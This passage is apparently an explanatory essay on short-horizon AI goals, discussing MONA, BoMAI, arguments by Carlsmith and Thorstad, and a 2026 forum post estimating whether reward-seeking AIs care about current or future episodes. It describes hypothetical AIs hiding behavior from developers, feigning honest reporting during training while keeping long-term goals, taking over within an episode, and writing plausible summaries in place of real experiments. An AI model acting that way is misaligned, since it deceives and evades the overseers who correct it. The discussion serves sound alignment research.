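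Some people go further and argue that a system able to reason about the distant future will probably come to care about it. In one online debate, a participant accepted that a capable but short-sighted system was possible, but argued that nobody knows how to train a system to plan without also giving it the motive to do so. The reply was that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A paperclip maximizer that always prefers one paperclip now to 100 a minute later has a coherent goal, however intelligent it is. Another participant said that a rational agent's discount rate should match something in the world, such as the interest rate. This confuses pure time preference with the return an agent gives up by not investing.

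The main disagreement therefore isn't about coherence. The MONA experiments show that limiting what training reinforces can keep a model from learning a particular two-step trick, even when the model has tried it. They don't show what goals the model has, or what would happen if it had long-term goals before this training began.

Carlsmith questions whether the work people need requires AIs with long-horizon goals. Even if a task is too hard for humans and takes years, one AI may not have to pursue the result for years in the way that worries people. One system could propose the next experiment and others could check it, each working on a problem it can finish in an hour. Someone would still have to judge whether the steps add up to progress, which is the overseer's job in MONA. A long horizon also wouldn't be enough to make a system dangerous, because, as Thorstad argued, an agent may not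 pursue power even when power would be useful.

A 2026 forum post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, discusses AIs that want reward for its own sake. Some might care only about reward in the current episode, while others might also want it for future copies of themselves. The post argues that the first kind would probably be easier to control, because they would have little reason to help other copies or to hide their behavior so that developers keep using them. They could still be dangerous if they could take over within one episode.

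The post gives reasons to expect either kind. A model's early training includes a lot of text that treats all copies of an AI as one individual, which may encourage it to care about rewards for every copy. Later training could correct this if episodes affect one another. Suppose developers reward a model for honestly reporting in one episode how it cheated in an earlier one. A model trying to protect its future chances to cheat would stay silent and lose reward, so training would tend to change its goal. But the model might instead learn to report honestly during training and keep its long-term goal for later.

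Its lead author tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a reward-seeking system in the near future would care only about the current episode, the period its training rewards. The other 45% covers systems with longer-term aims, with 20% for those that don't try to protect their aims from training and 25% for those that do. The estimate doesn't cover how likely AI systems are to seek reward in the first place.

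### What a short horizon costs

A truly short-sighted agent won't do long-range work for its own reasons. If its discounting has a half-life of 1.8 days, it values the result of a month's research at about a hundred-thousandth of an immediate result. It would rather write a plausible summary today than run the experiment. Rewarding it for each stage of the work can help, but it will care about doing each stage well only as far as the reward depends on it, since it places almost no value on the finished project.

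The agent also neglects delayed harm. Someone who cares only about the next second might throw a brick because they enjoy throwing it, even though it will hit a person two seconds later. With a half-life of 1.8 days, a harm one year away is about 200 half-lives away. The agent would accept that harm to make one more paperclip now, even if its goal counted the harm as 10³⁰ times as bad as the loss of one paperclip. An agent with no interest in power might still poison a river or wear out its machines, because the damage comes later.

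BoMAI has a similar weakness. If the operator asks for a medical treatment, the AI tries to propose one that the operator will rate highly before the door opens. It has no incentive to cause side effects that appear ten years later, and it has an incentive to prevent them only if the operator thinks to ask about them. Under MONA, the overseer can withhold approval from an action that would cause delayed harm, but only if they foresee the harm.
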